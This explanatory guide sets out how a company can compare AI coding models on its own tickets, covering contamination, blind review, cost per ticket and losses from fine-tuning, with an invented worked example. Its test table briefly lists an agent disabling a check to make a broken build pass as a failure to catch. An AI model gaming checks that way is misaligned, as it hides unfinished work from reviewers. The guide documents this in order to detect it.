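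The vendor must not have seen the tasks, which is hard to guarantee if the buyer's engineers already use its product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its model into training signals. If the buyer's sessions feed such training, the buyer could end up testing the model on tickets it has already been trained on. The buyer should check its data settings, or use tickets from teams that don't use the tool.

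For each task, the buyer restores the code to its state just before the human fix, removes the later history, and blocks the model's access to the web, the issue tracker and the code review system. The request can also leak the answer, so Jha and colleagues removed requests that cited the finished change by its number. In a very large codebase, old versions may no longer build because the tools they need have expired. Meta therefore starts from today's code, reverses only the human fix, and drops any ticket where the reversal causes conflicts.

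Tests used for grading should fail on the unrepaired code because of the bug itself. Jha and colleagues ran each test three times and ignored the first two results, because early runs often failed while the test environment was still starting up. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) adds a useful check, which is to run a model known to be much weaker. If that model passes as many tasks as the strong models, something is probably wrong with the tasks or the grading.

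### Running and grading

Each model should run in the product and at the settings the company would pay for. Both should run within the same few days, and the company should record the version and cost of every attempt.

Engineers who maintain the code then decide whether they would merge each patch, without knowing which model wrote it, and record how many minutes they spent. Each engineer reviews only one patch per ticket, because reading the first would make the second quicker to judge. Reviewing can take a lot of time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code.

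Testing a single attempt also leaves out the conversation that normally follows. Cursor reports that in June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with at least 12 turns. The extra turns may not have caused the difference, because people may persist when things are going well. A buyer whose engineers normally send work back can allow each model one round of comments and add the extra review time to its cost.

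### A trial from start to finish

Marlow, an invented hotel chain, pays for Summit and has read Alder's claim that Heron 2 beats it by five points on booking software. Marlow's agents handle 4,000 tickets a year, and switching would cost $12,000. An engineer costs $90 an hour. When reviewers reject a patch, an engineer spends another 100 minutes, or $150, doing the work by hand. Marlow writes down this rule:

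> We will switch to Heron if our best estimate is that it saves at least $3 per ticket and the 95% interval rules out a loss of more than $5 per ticket.

It draws 150 tickets and runs each model once per ticket. These are the reviewers' decisions:

| | Summit accepted | Summit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Heron accepted | 66 | 21 |
| Heron rejected | 12 | 51 |

Reviewers accepted 87 of Heron's patches and 78 of Summit's, a lead of six points for Heron. The 33 discordant tickets split 21 to 12, which gives p = 0.16, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.4 to +13.4 points. Marlow therefore can't confirm that Heron is the more accurate model. It still has to choose one, so it works out the costs:

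| | Heron | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees, 150 attempts | $90 | $300 |
| Review time | 30 hours, $2,700 | 27.5 hours, $2,475 |
| Cost per accepted change | $32.07 | $35.58 |
| Doing rejected tickets by hand | $9,450 | $10,800 |
| Total cost per ticket | $81.60 | $90.50 |

The cost per accepted change is the fees plus the review time for all 150 patches, divided by the number accepted. Heron's fee is 70% lower per attempt, but its cost per accepted change is only 10% lower, because reviewing makes up 97% of the cost. If reviewers had accepted equally many patches from both models, Heron would have had no price advantage, because each of its patches took a minute longer to review, which costs $1.50, and its fee is only $1.40 lower.

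Cost per accepted change leaves out the tickets that come back to an engineer, so Marlow bases its decision on the last row. Heron saves $8.90 per ticket. Each percentage point of acceptance is worth $1.50 per ticket, so the interval for the saving runs from a loss of about $2 to a gain of about $20. Both conditions hold, so Marlow switches. The interval doesn't include chance differences in review time, so before switching, Marlow should check that a few unusually long reviews don't account for much of the result.

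Price gaps narrow similarly in real usage data. Gergely discusses figures that Cursor published about its customers in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Opus 4.7 cost nearly ten times as much per request as Cursor's Composer 2.5, but only about five times as much per accepted line of code. Gergely points out that Cursor has an interest in making Composer look cheap. Neither figure includes the developers' time.

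### When the less accurate model is the better purchase

Marlow also has thousands of routine library upgrades. Automated tests do most of the checking, so an engineer spends only one minute on each. In a separate trial, reviewers accept 80% of Heron's upgrades and 90% of Summit's. Suppose this difference is real.

With Summit alone, each upgrade costs $3.50 in fees and review. Marlow could instead try Heron first, at $2.10, and send only the failures to Summit, for an average of $2.10 + 0.2 × $3.50, or $2.80 per upgrade. The acceptance rate wouldn't fall. Even if Summit can do every upgrade that Heron can, it can do ten more out of every 100, so the two together still reach 90%.

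If Marlow could buy only one model, Heron would be cheaper as long as a failed upgrade cost less than $14, or about nine minutes of an engineer's time.

The difference in price can be much larger. In November 2026, Cursor listed Fable 5.2 with a score of 56.5% at $10.51 per task on the latest version of CursorBench, and Haiku 5.5 with 37.5% at $0.31. If patches from both take equally long to review, Haiku is the better buy for such work when a failure costs less than about $54. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, Nate Schmidt of Cursor describes using Fable 5 for the hardest problems and lighter models for routine work.

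### Losses outside the niche

Training a model on one kind of coding task can make it worse at others, and a random sample of tickets may contain too few of those other tasks to show the decline.

Google has published some of the clearest measurements. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, trained Gemini further on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal code and engineering records. These are pass@1 scores, in percent, on three kinds of work outside that niche:

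| Model | Data science | Code from plain-language requests | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| First specialised version | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Revised version | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

Google trained the first version from Gemini's final pretrained checkpoint. It started the revised version from an earlier checkpoint and mixed in some of the original training data. This recovered most of the loss, but the revised version still scored four to seven points below plain Gemini on each test. A vendor that tested only on internal Google work would have missed both the collapse and the smaller loss that remained.

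Training on one popular benchmark's style of task can have a similar effect. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested public models fine-tuned on SWE-bench-style bug fixing. The models had to write, complete and repair single functions in Django, the repository with the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Across seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the success rate fell from 52.4% before fine-tuning to 43.1% after. However, 47.2% of the regressions were formatting or parsing errors. The models ran without a harness, so they might do better in the one they were trained for.

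Fine-tuning can also weaken instruction following. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which isn't specific to coding, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities, including instruction following, by an average of 33.2 points. But FORM-8B lost very little on its general tests. The size of the loss depends too much on the training for a buyer to assume either result.

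Marlow could therefore add about ten tasks of each of these kinds:

| What to test | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of work | Repair a broken build | The build still fails, or the model disables a check |
| Longer tasks | Add loyalty points to booking, billing and email | Any part of the request is missing |
| Unfamiliar languages | Fix a reporting script written in R | The code is invalid or gives wrong figures |
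| Security | Search bookings by guest name | A guest's text can alter the database query |
| Instructions | Fix refunds without adding a library | The patch adds one, even if it works |
| Mistaken requests | Fix a fault that the user blames on the wrong file | The model edits that file and leaves the fault |

Marlow should report these groups separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining different kinds of work into one private score makes it ambiguous in the same way as a public leaderboard. Ten tasks can reveal only a large loss, which is the kind that would change the decision to buy.

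Longer tasks deserve the most attention if the vendor built on an open model. Lu and colleagues report that the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 37% on the broadest set of tasks in the original FrontierCode, while Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. On a harder set, they scored 16% and 34.3%. Even the best agents often leave long tasks unfinished. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and harness on 43 substantial requests from mature company codebases, and the best combination delivered everything requested in only 14.0% of them.

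A model fine-tuned for one programming language can also get worse at another. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning for a single language caused forgetting, with a 16.4% decline in the C++ case. A more selective method limited the decline to 5.4%.

### Whether benchmark gains reach finished work

A US export control directive cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 from 12 June 2026, three days after its release, until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment. Most affected developers went back to Opus 4.8, whose SWE-bench Pro score was 10.8 points below Fable 5's.

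Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days and followed their public pull requests before, during and after the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Hua adjusted for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected everyone on the same day.

With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades between Claude models, where the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. After the upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

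The merge rate had little room to rise, since developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly means that the developer considered the work finished. The data can't show whether Fable 5 saved time.

The study also measures the effect of having access to Fable 5 more than the effect of using it. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the affected developers' pull requests named it. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 2.7 points per pull request that used Fable 5, and a gain of up to 8 points would still fit the data. Hua could include only pull requests whose descriptions named the model, which are about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests.

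Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do, which fits the high merge rates. A buyer with similar work has little reason to pay for a ten-point benchmark lead, though the study can't show how valuable Fable 5 is on problems that Opus 4.8 fails to solve.

Google's live experiment had a very different result. Its specialised model scored only about 5% higher than plain Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, in relative terms. In September 2025, Kini and colleagues randomly assigned 29,000 Google developers to one model or the other for seven working days without telling them which they had. These are the relative changes with the specialised model:

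| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Conversational iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Acceptance of the model's blocks of code | +4.5% |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | +11% to +14% |
| Survival of accepted code into the final submission | +16.8% |

Google built both models and didn't publish the starting values. The developers could also tell something was different, since some with plain Gemini looked for ways to get the specialised model back. The experiment measures the gain over the base model, so it can't show that the specialised model would beat another company's frontier model. But it is strong evidence that fine-tuning on a company's own code can help its developers more than a public benchmark would suggest.

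Coding-tool companies run such experiments too. Jackson and colleagues report that after an update to Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, but they give no sample size or confidence intervals. Live tests can also stop a bad release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that users accepted fewer suggestions in an early attempt to replace separate models with a single one, and that further training targeted the problem.

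A large company can randomly assign its own developers to models after an offline trial, but Jha and colleagues note that reaching a significant result takes weeks. Comparing developers who chose their own models is quicker but unreliable. Hua pooled pull requests from July and August and found that those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and repository, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant.

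### When to repeat the trial

A new frontier release is a reason to repeat the trial if the new model could plausibly exceed the margin in the buyer's rule. A major change to the buyer's code, such as a move to another framework, is another reason, because the old tickets no longer represent the upcoming work.

Silent changes by the vendor are harder to notice. Cursor can deploy a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, after checking it for significant regressions. Faults in the product also matter. Hua notes that a quality problem in Claude Code affected two Opus models from 16 to 20 April 2026. Marlow could rerun a small set of tickets every month and look into any sharp drop. It should replace some tickets each time.

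### A 30-task version

A trial with 30 tickets cuts Marlow's reviewing time from 57.5 hours to about 11.5, but it is too small to test Alder's claim of a five-point lead. If each model solved three tickets that the other missed, they would tie, and the 95% interval would run from 16 points in Summit's favour to 16 points in Heron's. Marlow could then rule out a gap of 20 points, but not one of 5 or 10.

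A small trial is better at finding serious faults. If Heron introduced a security hole in one patch out of ten, 30 patches would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If reviewers who can recognise these holes find none in the 30 patches, Marlow can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%.

Marlow could also treat the 30 tickets as the first stage of the full trial, if it decides to do so in advance. It should stop after that stage only to reject Heron. If it also stopped whenever Heron was ahead, it would sometimes buy a model that had only been lucky on those tickets.
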